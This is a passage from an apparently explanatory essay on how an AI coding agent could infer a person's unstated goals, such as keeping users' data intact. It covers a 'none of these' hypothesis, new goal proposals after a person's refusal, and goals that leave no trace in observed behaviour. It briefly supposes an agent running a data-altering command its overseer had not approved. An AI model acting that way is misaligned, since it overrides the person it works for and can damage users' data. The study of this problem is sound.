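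Adding the option does little to help the agent choose tests. If the option assigns equal probability to running the command and refusing it, the third repository scores about 0.035 bits instead of zero. So does every other two-outcome test on which the four goals agree, such as whether the person prefers a blue button to a green one. The option gives the agent a small reason to check the assumptions the four goals share, but it doesn't help the agent decide which one to check.

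### New proposals after a surprise

Once the agent notices that none of its hypotheses fit, it can show the refusal to a language model and ask for new ones. The refusal is much better evidence than the one-line repair in the shop's code, because the prompt includes the command, the stored orders and the person's decision. The model might propose that the person wants to keep users' data intact, wants to approve every change to the database, doesn't have permission to run the command or doesn't trust commands found on the internet.

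The agent can again choose the test it expects to be most informative. A command that copies the orders into a new file without altering the originals would separate the first goal from the second, if the person counts a new file as a change to the database. If the person runs an equally unfamiliar command that doesn't touch the data, distrust of commands becomes a poor explanation.

The model may still fail to write the right goal, as it seems to have done for most of the science questions in Ma and colleagues' experiment. It may also keep an old goal by adding an exception, as GPT-4 did with its failed rules, so that "fix the reported bug" becomes "fix the reported bug, except with this command". That fits the refusal but doesn't tell the agent what to do with a different command that deletes customers' addresses. The system also has to notice when a result is surprising. The Zendo system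 had a version of this problem when the researchers let it consider rules that hold only most of the time. This made its judgments more like people's, but its score fell from 6.55 to 5.35. One likely reason is that when a rule allows exceptions, the system can treat a contradictory result as noise, so it has less reason to replace the rule.

### When the missing goal has left no trace

All three methods need some behaviour that the listed goals predict badly. If the agent watched only repairs that didn't touch users' data, "fix the reported bug" and "fix the bug and keep users' data intact" predict every observation equally well. β stays high, the "none of these" option becomes less probable, and no observation is surprising. Kleine Buening and colleagues' learner would have the same problem if none of its candidate rewards included lava and it had watched the expert only in mazes without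 lava.

This can easily happen by chance. If one repair in 200 affects stored data, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the first 20 does, and a 37 per cent chance that none of the first 200 does. The agent may then be the first to handle such a repair.

If someone mentions the goal, or a language model writes it without any evidence, the agent can at least test for it. The observations can't raise its probability, but a probability of 5 per cent is enough to give the third repository a score above zero.

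Designers can also use some tests for situations that no hypothesis singles out. In Zendo, the system scored 0.71 points lower (out of 8) with random experiments than with the most informative ones, so the loss from adding some variety may be acceptable. Choosing random repositories wouldn't help much here, because only one repair in 200 involves stored data. The designers would have to vary things that the listed goals don't mention, such as whether a repair alters records, sends emails or moves money, which means they would have to think of stored data themselves.
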